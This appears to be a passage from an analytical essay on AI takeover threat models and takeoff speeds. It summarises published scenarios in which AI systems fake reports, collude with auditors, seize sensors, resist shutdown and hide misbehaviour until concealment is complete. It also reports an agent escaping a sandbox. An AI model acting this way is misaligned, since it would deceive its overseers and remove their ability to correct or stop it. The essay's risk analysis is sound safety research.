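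The second part begins with inner misalignment. Developers train many systems and keep the ones that perform well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also perform well, because doing so gets it more responsibility. The developers' tests therefore cannot distinguish it from an honest system. Occasionally a system misbehaves openly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears, or a police system resists officials' attempts to shut it down. People repair these failures, and if they do it well, they may never see a failure large enough to justify an expensive response.

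Meanwhile, society grows so dependent on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have much less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few systems, the disruption spreads, and the influence-seeking systems come out of the crisis in control. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and the automated army ignores it. The leaders panic and try to respond, but have to do so through the same machines.

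In this second part, people fail to understand a system during training, before any institution has delegated work to it, because they cannot infer its goal from its good behaviour. Tools that read a model's internal activity would help if they became reliable. People can notice the early failures, but by the time they recognise the pattern, it may be too late to act.

Christiano's third story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), assumes that people respond to problems more competently than he expects, but they still lose control. AI runs factories, invests money and designs drones. Before long people cannot judge a factory's design or a war plan, so they judge by results, some of which are faked. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city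 and corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

Developers respond sensibly by penalizing any result that later proves false, adding cameras and satellites, and having other systems audit the auditors. Each fix works, but the systems learn to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem, and machines increasingly build and maintain the sensors that would reveal one. In the end the systems seize the sensors and data centres, send themselves favourable reports forever, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

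In this scenario, people lose understanding when they begin to judge only by results. They train AI watchdogs to look for danger, and at first the warnings lead to real improvements. Later the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, nobody can tell the true ones from the false, and people stop listening. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that people who deploy AI today often have to understand the task quite well, but that AI may take over this work too. He guesses that the change from a slightly strange world to a runaway one would take between 3 and 30 years, and sets the story near the fast end.

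### Economies that run without people

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a danger that comes from competition between companies. In his "production web" scenario, software firms sell assistants that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that refuse to use them fall behind, so nearly all adopt them, and engineers' jobs are soon automated too. The most automated companies in construction, materials and manufacturing trade mainly with one another until they need nothing from outside. They stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Goods become cheap and plentiful. But the companies' goal is in effect to maximize production, which doesn't include keeping people alive, so they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

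Companies are no longer understood by their regulators or even their directors, who can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Some directors are worried, but the test under competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are better supplied than ever. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them.

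Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, closing or repairing one company would change little, because its competitors would take over its role. The comparison explains the idea well, but the retellings are not evidence that real economies would be as hard to divert, because Critch wrote all three endings.

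The "flash economy" is a much faster version.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | A company releases free software that can negotiate deals and run a business by itself |
| Day 60 | Dozens of automated organisations are using it |
| Day 90 | Many of them can predict human institutions very reliably, including the stock market |
| Day 150 | They have deals with almost every major company |
| Months 6 to 12 | One of them builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000 |
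| Year 2 | They get the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by threats, then cover the land with factories that build more factories |

Human understanding falls behind at around day 90, when the automated organisations can predict people far better than people can predict them. Well-connected executives and intelligence agencies notice, but most other people see free houses and cheerful news, some of it from websites the organisations secretly run. Governments are slower to fight a boom than they would be to fight a pandemic.

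The physical steps are the least convincing part of the scenario. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become 60 million in ten days. Mines, power supplies and transport probably could not keep up. A slower second year would give governments more time, although by then they would already depend on the organisations.

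### One project pulls ahead

Power is spread among many AI systems in both of Critch's stories. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) asked whether a gradual takeoff could instead leave one project able to defeat everyone else. In his scenario, AI speeds up research everywhere. The leading companies stop publishing and live on money from investors or governments, so they can use everyone else's discoveries while keeping their own secret. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks and spying reduce that to six months. But research is by then so fast that a six-month lead equals decades of progress at the old pace, and the leader, or a misaligned AI inside it, could take over the world.

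Kokotajlo argued that during the industrial era, a country with technology 30 years ahead of its time could have conquered everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough. He gave the scenario at least a 30% chance if takeoff was gradual in this sense.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later corrected a mistake he had made, because a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose the leader has 300 discoveries that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival makes 100 a year, so the lead is three years. If public research then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to catch up. At that speed Kokotajlo's rule requires a three-year lead, so the leader would need 3,000 secret discoveries. He still thought that a company might win if it did about 30% of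 the important research itself, or if it gained control of its own government by lobbying and less respectable methods.

In this scenario, outsiders lose understanding first because the leader hides what it can do. Only insiders and successful spies could tell how far ahead it is. The insiders may not know whether their AI is misaligned, and a race gives them a reason not to stop and check.

### Harm that accumulates

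In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that smaller harms from AI could add up, like greenhouse gas emissions, until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. This would not require a takeover. It would be a second route to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which philosophers such as Toby Ord have treated as a single decisive event.

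Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones appear because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. Partial recoveries along the way could easily persuade people that the worst is over.

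Public understanding fails once forged evidence looks real and people have no shared way to check a claim. Anyone can notice the separate harms, but a cybersecurity agency and an employment ministry would each see only its own part of the problem. Kasirzadeh does not specify the thresholds at which recovery becomes impossible, so nobody can yet use the hypothesis to estimate how close a society is to collapse. Many societies have also rebuilt after wars that did far more immediate damage than any of these harms.

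### Comparing the scenarios

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared most of these stories in 2021 using the variables in this table. The entries are simplified, and the last row adds Kasirzadeh's scenario.

| Scenario | Speed | AI systems | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Can people fix faults as they appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence | Days to months | One | Outer or inner | Matters little after release | No time |
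| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Years | Many | Outer | Strong | For a while |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Years, then a sudden crisis | Many | Inner | Strong | Only the visible ones |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Years | Many | Outer | Fairly strong | Yes, until near the end |
| Production web | Years | Many | Outer | Very strong | For a while, but few try |
| Flash economy | Months | Several | Outer | Strong | Perhaps, but there is little time |
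| One project pulls ahead | Years | One wins | Outer or inner | A race for dominance | Not before it wins |
| Accumulative risk | Years or decades | Many | Not required | Varies | One at a time, but not together |

The last column implies that misalignment is most dangerous when developers can fix some faults but not all, as Clarke and Martin concluded. If developers could fix every fault, misalignment would cause no disaster, and if they could fix none, early accidents would probably frighten people into stopping. In between, repairs work well enough to win people's confidence and then fail on more powerful systems. An agency that has corrected its software ten times has good evidence that it can correct that software, but much weaker evidence that it could correct a more capable replacement.

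The slow scenarios depend on competitive pressure strong enough to keep people automating despite warnings, and the historical evidence that this would happen is mixed. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have fought wars in which one might have given them an advantage. But countries kept increasing their use of fossil fuels for decades after scientists warned about the climate. AI may be closer to fossil fuels as long as its benefits are immediate and most of the harm falls later, on other people. A disaster that clearly hurt the company or army responsible would make the comparison with nuclear weapons more apt.

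Researchers disagree about which scenario is most likely. In a survey published in 2021, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, the respondents gave an 18% chance to the scenario in the first part of *What failure looks like*, 16% to the one in the second part, 16% to a sudden superintelligence, and the remaining half to war, misuse and other causes. These answers are more than five years old.

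### How a slow phase can end suddenly

Dependence on AI can grow for years without doing visible harm, because it matters only when the AI stops working. Suppose an electricity company's AI fails once a year and takes four days to repair. In the first year, staff could run the grid by hand for 30 days. They get less practice each year and some of them leave, so that period halves annually, to 15 days, then 7.5, then 3.75. Staff can keep the grid running through the first three failures, but the fourth causes a blackout even though it is no worse than the others. If the repair itself needs electricity, it could take weeks instead of four days.

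A smaller failure of this kind occurred on 20 October 2025, when a fault at Amazon's cloud computing business disrupted services at many seemingly unrelated companies. Woods (2025) cites it as an example of how one breakdown in shared infrastructure can disable many other systems, and notes that outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare followed within about a month. Amazon traced its fault to automated software that manages network addresses. Its engineers had to correct the error by hand, which they could do because they still understood the system.

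*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, but in the second part of *What failure looks like*, the gradual loss makes the sudden one possible. Chin also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with closely connected parts, small faults can combine into a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended. For example, a cyberattack might disable an army's supply software. Without any other system malfunctioning, the army's planning AI could respond by moving fuel away from civilian power stations, causing a blackout that stops the courts' computers and prevents the police from getting warrants.

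A bid for power by AI systems might look much like an accident for the first few hours. After an accident, people can restart or replace the systems if somebody knows how, but systems that were seeking influence would resist. An army that relied on them for communications and supplies would have to fight them with equipment it could no longer trust.

When many automated systems fail at once, the failure sometimes ends quickly. On 6 May 2010, automated trading contributed to a crash in American share prices that took the Dow Jones index to about 9% below the previous day's close. An exchange's software then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and within about half an hour prices had recovered much of the loss. The pause worked because the exchange had set it up beforehand and because nobody needs to trade shares every second. A hospital or an air defence system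 under attack can't safely pause.

### The point of no return and economic growth

Kokotajlo has argued that the point of no return could come before powerful AI shows up in economic statistics. For AI to raise growth noticeably, companies throughout the world have to buy it, install it and reorganise their work around it. To take power, an AI system or the people who control it only have to overcome their opponents, perhaps through a few important institutions. Taking power may also require different abilities, so an AI that is excellent at persuasion or hacking could be dangerous before it could run a factory.

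Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and anyone else would already have found this very hard to reverse, but world economic growth did not clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century. The analogy is loose, as Kokotajlo accepts, and in 1700 China and Japan were still well beyond European control. He also reports that Christiano was unconvinced, partly because companies could bring AI products to market much faster than earlier inventions, so growth would accelerate before the point of no return. Kokotajlo's claim is modest, since he allows that this point could also come years after growth accelerates.

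The argument is stronger for the loss of human skill in institutions. If a country stops training judges, or an army loses the last staff who can plan without AI, economic output doesn't fall and may even rise slightly, because training costs money and takes people away from other work. A government that waited for growth to surge before protecting these skills could find that the people who could teach them had retired.

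### Davidson's three-year takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of a continuous but fast takeoff. In its central forecast, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI far beyond human ability would follow within another year. Employers might take much longer to adopt AI than it took to become capable of the work. A law degree also takes about three years, so a court that responded at the 20% mark by recruiting students would get its first graduates at about the time AI became able to do all jobs.

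The model measures progress by the computing power needed to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every job would need roughly 10,000 times as much as AI able to do a fifth of them, but his range was from ten to a billion times. Investors would fund some of the increase, and AI would supply more by improving chips and software, which would help produce better AI.

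Copying makes this feedback powerful. In one of Davidson's examples, the computers that had trained a human-level AI in four months could then run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If doubling the efficiency of AI software would by then take people 4 million years of combined work, dividing that work among the copies would reduce the time to about two weeks. Davidson allowed about a month. In practice, the copies might have to wait for experiments to finish or for factories to make new chips. With cautious enough assumptions, the model produces no sudden acceleration.

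The central forecast was that AI would be able to do all jobs in about 2043, which now looks late. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realized and is improving faster. He is less certain that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all of the research. AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of computing power. He thinks this refutes the economists who expected a shortage to limit progress almost at once, but that a shortage could still do so later.

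### Where things stand in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. If the trend continued, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

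The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of error would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. This matters less than it seems to, because at the current pace horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

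Models have made less progress on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

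Institutions and productivity change much more slowly than AI capabilities. India's draft rules on AI in courts were still a draft after about five months. At METR's rate, time horizons would nearly triple in that time. The Pentagon took about half a year just to change suppliers. The number of Maven users doubled in about eight months, but a new user can start work long before an army has rewritten its procedures. In a rich country where output per hour grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years.

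Fast progress in AI and slow change elsewhere fit the opening of several scenarios. Institutions are delegating under competitive pressure, developers are fixing faults as they appear, and customers mostly benefit, as in the production web and in Christiano's two stories of outer misalignment. But in those stories the crisis comes only after AI runs most of the economy, which it is far from doing now. The present also resembles the start of Kokotajlo's scenario, because a few companies are improving their AI much faster than everyone else can absorb it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example of the secrecy that the scenario depends on. However, several companies have models of similar strength, so no one appears to have a lead as large as Kokotajlo thought necessary.

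AI's abilities are clearly improving faster than electricity spread, but its economic effects might still take as long as electricity's did if reorganising institutions is as slow as redesigning factories was. Accumulative risk is also possible, but faked videos and hijacked devices are not evidence of it, because they would be just as common in a society that was coping with them. Even after a steady trend, AI research could suddenly speed up once models acquire the judgment they now lack.

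That could happen before most courts and police forces have delegated much. Christiano expected that in a fast enough takeoff, AI would not have time to spread widely, and the same failures would occur inside an AI laboratory. Its researchers would then be the first to approve work they could no longer follow, and judges who still wrote their rulings without AI could not help them.

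## Whether a gradual transition is safer

Researchers who worry about AI mostly prefer a gradual takeoff to a rapid one, because it gives people more time to find and correct mistakes. But "gradual" can mean that AI's abilities grow without sudden jumps, that the transition takes many years, or that institutions are slow to use existing AI. A transition can be gradual in one of these senses and abrupt in another.

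### Three meanings of "gradual"

| Meaning | How it could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Ability grows without jumps | Each model resembles the last, so old tests and repairs still apply | Smooth growth can be extremely fast |
| The transition takes many years | Researchers, lawmakers and schools have time to respond | People may spend the years growing more dependent |
| Institutions adopt AI slowly | Early faults affect few people | AI could become dangerous in a laboratory first |

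Smooth growth can have sudden effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about the AI in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15. The AI transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200, although its rate of improvement hasn't changed.

Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, predicted in 2018 that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than anything in economic history, so even defenders of the gradual view expected a few years of very rapid change.

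Christiano now expects less time than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and his call for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably be able to replace all of an AI company's researchers sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. All three were responding to METR's estimate of how much research at Anthropic has sped up, so all three would be wrong if that estimate is too high. If they are right, AI could improve smoothly from month to month but still too fast for a legislature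 to pass a law in time.

Institutions can adopt automation at very different speeds. The Dutch grants office took about thirty years to automate its decisions, while the number of people using the Pentagon's Maven system doubled in eight months.

### Why people prefer a gradual transition

A fault does less harm in a weak system than in a powerful one, and people may learn from it how to avoid the same fault later. The invented case in the South African school dispute embarrassed an acting judge, but three other judges corrected the mistake. If AI had first invented a case when it was already deciding every dispute in the country, there might have been nobody to correct it.

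Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, argue that safety research today is limited because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. In a slow takeoff, researchers could study something close to the dangerous system, which might make their work several times more valuable. The public would also see the danger approaching, and support for safety work could match or exceed that for work on climate change. They suggest that perhaps hundreds of times as much work might then go into securing a good outcome.

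A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up, so no single project is likely to gain a decisive lead. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see advantages in this, since the world would depend less on one system behaving well and the balance of power would change less abruptly. But they think it is unclear whether having many powerful AI projects is good overall.

They conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff but direct today's safety research at a fast one. An extra researcher now makes more difference if takeoff is fast, because the research that exists beforehand may be all there is, whereas in a slow takeoff many others will join the work later.

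In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest course was for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason is that computing power gets cheaper over time. Suppose every company stopped training new models for several years, and by the end the same money bought 16 times as much computing power. The first company to resume could use all of it at once, and its model might be far more capable than any that researchers had tested. If development continued steadily, companies would use the extra computing power as it became available.

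Supporters of this version also think a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems, and legislators, who usually respond to problems they can see, have products to regulate. Companies could use each model to help make the next one safe, which is more plausible if the two are similar. Agreement might also be easier now, while only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

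The weakness of this plan is that a company has much more influence over when takeoff starts than over how fast it goes. If the technology itself makes takeoff fast, starting early only gives up the years that would have come before it. An early start does have one advantage for armies and courts, which its supporters rarely mention. If powerful AI arrives before these institutions have delegated much of their work, they still have staff who can do it.

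Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", are optimistic because they expect adoption to be slow. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the changes people must make before those products become useful. They expect these changes to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives regulators time to learn what goes wrong.

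This argument concerns how institutions use AI, so AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 do not refute it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. That is less encouraging, because the programmers who supervised a coding agent missed most of its hidden faults. Slow adoption is safer only if people get better at controlling AI with practice, or if someone notices that they are not improving.

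### Why a gradual transition could be worse

A sudden danger gives people an obvious moment to refuse to go ahead. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on its largest collider in 2008, scientists examined whether the collisions could destroy the Earth. In both cases, the scientists knew which experiment might be dangerous and when it would begin, so they had to assess the risk first.

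A court that delegates its work over twenty years never decides on the whole change at once. It might first use AI for summaries, then for legal research, then for drafts in small cases. Suppose the court refuses any change with more than a 1% risk of serious and lasting harm, and it considers 100 changes with a risk of 0.5% each. It would approve every one of them, but the chance of at least one such harm would be about 39%. Under the same rule, the court would have refused the changes if they had been proposed together.

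This calculation assumes that the court's staff learn nothing from one change that would make the next one safer. If they did, the total risk would be lower. The two physics precedents are also weaker than they look. Both reviews were reassuring and both projects went ahead, so nobody knows whether the scientists would have stopped if the findings had been less certain.

Early success can make a whole society less careful, as it does individual reviewers. After ten years without a disaster, an official who still wants to test the software may seem alarmist, even if the latest version works quite differently from the one people learned to trust. A serious but limited accident could make people careful again. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led countries to agree on new rules for reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another. A gradual transition might produce such a warning, but it could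 equally go ten years without one.

Societies find it easier to give up a technology when its harm is visible and a substitute is available. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and refrigerator makers could switch to other gases. A country that has stopped training judges would have no such substitute if it decided, in its twentieth year of automation, that its courts had become too dependent on AI. Dependence can therefore be greatest just before the most dangerous systems arrive.

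A longer transition also lets more companies and countries build powerful AI. Suppose each has a 95% chance of keeping its most dangerous system under control. The chance that all succeed is about 86% with three of them and about 21% with thirty. The extra competitors are a serious danger if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest they may be a protection if they can contain it. Astral Codex Ten describes the same trade-off, in which a slow takeoff offers many chances to influence events but puts nobody in overall control, while a fast one might leave everything to a single project.

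### Would anyone use the warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, doubts that smooth progress would give people a useful warning. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he accepted that a slightly weaker AI will nearly always exist before a very powerful one. But the weaker AI may not do anything that alarms people, and the interval between the two may be short. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, for example, had one that almost worked an hour before they had one that did.

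Smaller disasters do not always come before large ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 happened without an earlier attack in which someone flew a small plane into a building and killed 100 people. Yudkowsky also pointed out that although Covid came in fairly predictable waves, governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories and American regulators moved slowly. He concluded that people who expect the public to become alarmed about AI often imagine everyone else reacting as they would.

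An AI system might have its own reasons not to give a warning. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, misbehaving would probably get it caught, so it would behave. Once it could hide everything, it might misbehave. A slight increase in its ability to hide could therefore change its behaviour completely, and people watching it would see a well-behaved system until it was too late.

Christiano replied that because developers are trying to make AI useful, a somewhat less useful version should come first. He argued that companies will sell it, so people will see AI change the world well before it becomes overwhelming. AI's progress since 2021 supports him on this point. More than a billion people use AI, and it has made major discoveries without yet surpassing people at everything.

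At least one company has also acted on a warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. This is evidence against the idea that companies will ignore every early warning. But OpenAI could respond only because it noticed the escape, so the case doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about concealment. An institution that is slowly losing its experts may never have such a clear incident.

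Even a clear warning is of limited use if nobody can solve the problem in time. If takeoff lasts ten years and the necessary safety research takes eleven, the world still enters the dangerous period without a solution. Adding researchers may not speed up the work enough, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that doing work in sequence has advantages, but think the amount of extra work done in a slow takeoff would probably outweigh them.

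People also have to accept the solution and use it. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists didn't agree until the 1960s. A company can adopt a safety method faster than scientists can accept a new theory, but every company with a dangerous model would have to adopt it. The argument is weaker if safety is a matter of degree, since nine years of research might prevent many of the failures that eleven would.

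### A race between delegation and repair

An invented example can show when slower adoption helps. Suppose the amount of work that an institution delegates doubles every T years, and a fault takes L years to find and repair. By the time of the repair, the amount of work exposed to the fault has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If L is three years, the results are as follows.

| Time for delegation to double (T) | Growth in exposure before the repair |
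|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 8 times |
| 6 months | 64 times |

Suppose two offices use a tool that wrongly refuses some benefit claims, and each takes three years to repair the fault. In both, the tool handles 1,000 claims a week when the fault first appears. If the number of claims given to the tool doubles every six years in one office and every year in the other, the tool will be handling about 1,400 claims a week in the first office and 8,000 in the second by the time of the repair. This is a strong argument for slow adoption, as long as the repair takes equally long in both offices.

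An office that delegates its work slowly may need longer to resume it by hand, because more of the people who used to do the work will have left by the time it reaches any given level of delegation. In the earlier model of staff skill, an office that delegated 90% of its work overnight still had all of its skill the next morning, while an office that took twenty years to reach 90% had 56% of its skill left.

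Suppose the repair time L is three years divided by the fraction of skill that remains, so repairs take three years with full skill and six with half. The next table shows the slower office, where delegation doubles every six years.

| Skill that remains | Repair time (L) | Growth in exposure before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 1.4 times |
| 1/2 | 6 years | 2 times |
| 1/4 | 12 years | 4 times |
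| 1/6 | 18 years | 8 times |
| 1/8 | 24 years | 16 times |

The faster office did the work by hand only a few years ago. If it still has nearly all of its skill, its exposure grows about eightfold. The slower office's exposure grows less than that unless it has lost more than five-sixths of its skill. With 56% of its skill left, its exposure would grow only 1.9 times. Going slowly therefore still helps after a moderate loss of skill, but not after a nearly complete one.

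Only the ratio of L to T matters in this example, so an office can protect itself by speeding up repairs instead of slowing delegation. If the faster office halved its repair time to 18 months, its exposure would grow by a factor of 2.8 instead of eight. It could also stop delegating more work once it found the fault. If finding the fault took two years and repairing it took one, exposure would then grow by a factor of four. AI could help by finding faults sooner, provided someone can tell whether it has found them all.

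Some real faults have lasted far longer than three years. The British Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in 1999. Its faults could make money appear to be missing from branch accounts, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff in cases that relied on its figures. A High Court judge confirmed only in 2019 that bugs could create such shortfalls. Horizon did not use AI, and its takeover of the accounts was not sudden. The extra time did little good because the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and the people it accused could not inspect it.

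### Deliberate slowing in late 2026

In autumn 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies called for slower progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast.

Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and protection against model theft. Amodei called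 six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, and outsiders have little way to find out.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining probably makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

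A waiting period before a new model can be used for AI research would do more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself, and he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

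Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the gain is limited because a company can continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, both far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

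Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time people need. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. It would probably also take an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His approach could be enough if safety research needs only another year, but a few extra months would not be enough if it needs ten years.

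OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, instead of waiting periods. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

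OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is only a proxy for ability. A company could train a model to hack computers or run a business without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much damage they could do.

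Other companies would also have to agree. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find this difficult. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the industry should set its own pace, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress. A company in the lead might benefit if everyone slowed down. That is a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

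### What slower AI does for institutions

None of these measures limits how much work a court, an army or a police force may delegate. Anthropic's delay does not affect the models its customers already have, so an institution can still give them more work during the six weeks. In the example of delegation and repair, the delay would change T only if the institution was waiting for the new model.

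Releasing new models less often could still help institutions that test the models they buy. Suppose a court needs six months to test a model properly, and a better one comes out every three months. The court must either use an untested model or keep using an older one. If a new model came out only once a year, the court could test it for six months and then use it for six months before a better one appeared. A delay of a few weeks is much too short for this. The court could get the same benefit by skipping models, though an army that fears a rival would find that harder.

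The waiting period is most useful inside AI laboratories, which are also at risk of losing control of their own work. It gives researchers some time to study a model before it influences their research. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could preserve some understanding of the research outside the company's chain of command, but they would need enough skill to do part of the research themselves.

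OpenAI thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a closer measure of human control than perplexity, and a court could apply a similar test before delegating more work. But even if a laboratory can monitor a model, a judge with a few minutes per case may not be able to check the model's rulings.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Institutions working at the pace of India's draft rules on AI in courts would gain little from Lifland's two to three days. They would gain much more from faster testing and repair, and from keeping enough experts to do both.

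### When each side is right

Gradual improvement in AI models makes people safer if weak models have similar faults to strong ones and people can see those faults. Both conditions hold fairly well when models invent court cases, because anyone can look up a citation and developers can measure whether new models invent fewer. They hold much less well when a model behaves well only because it expects a test. Yudkowsky's doubts apply most strongly to that kind of model, even if each new model differs only slightly from the last.

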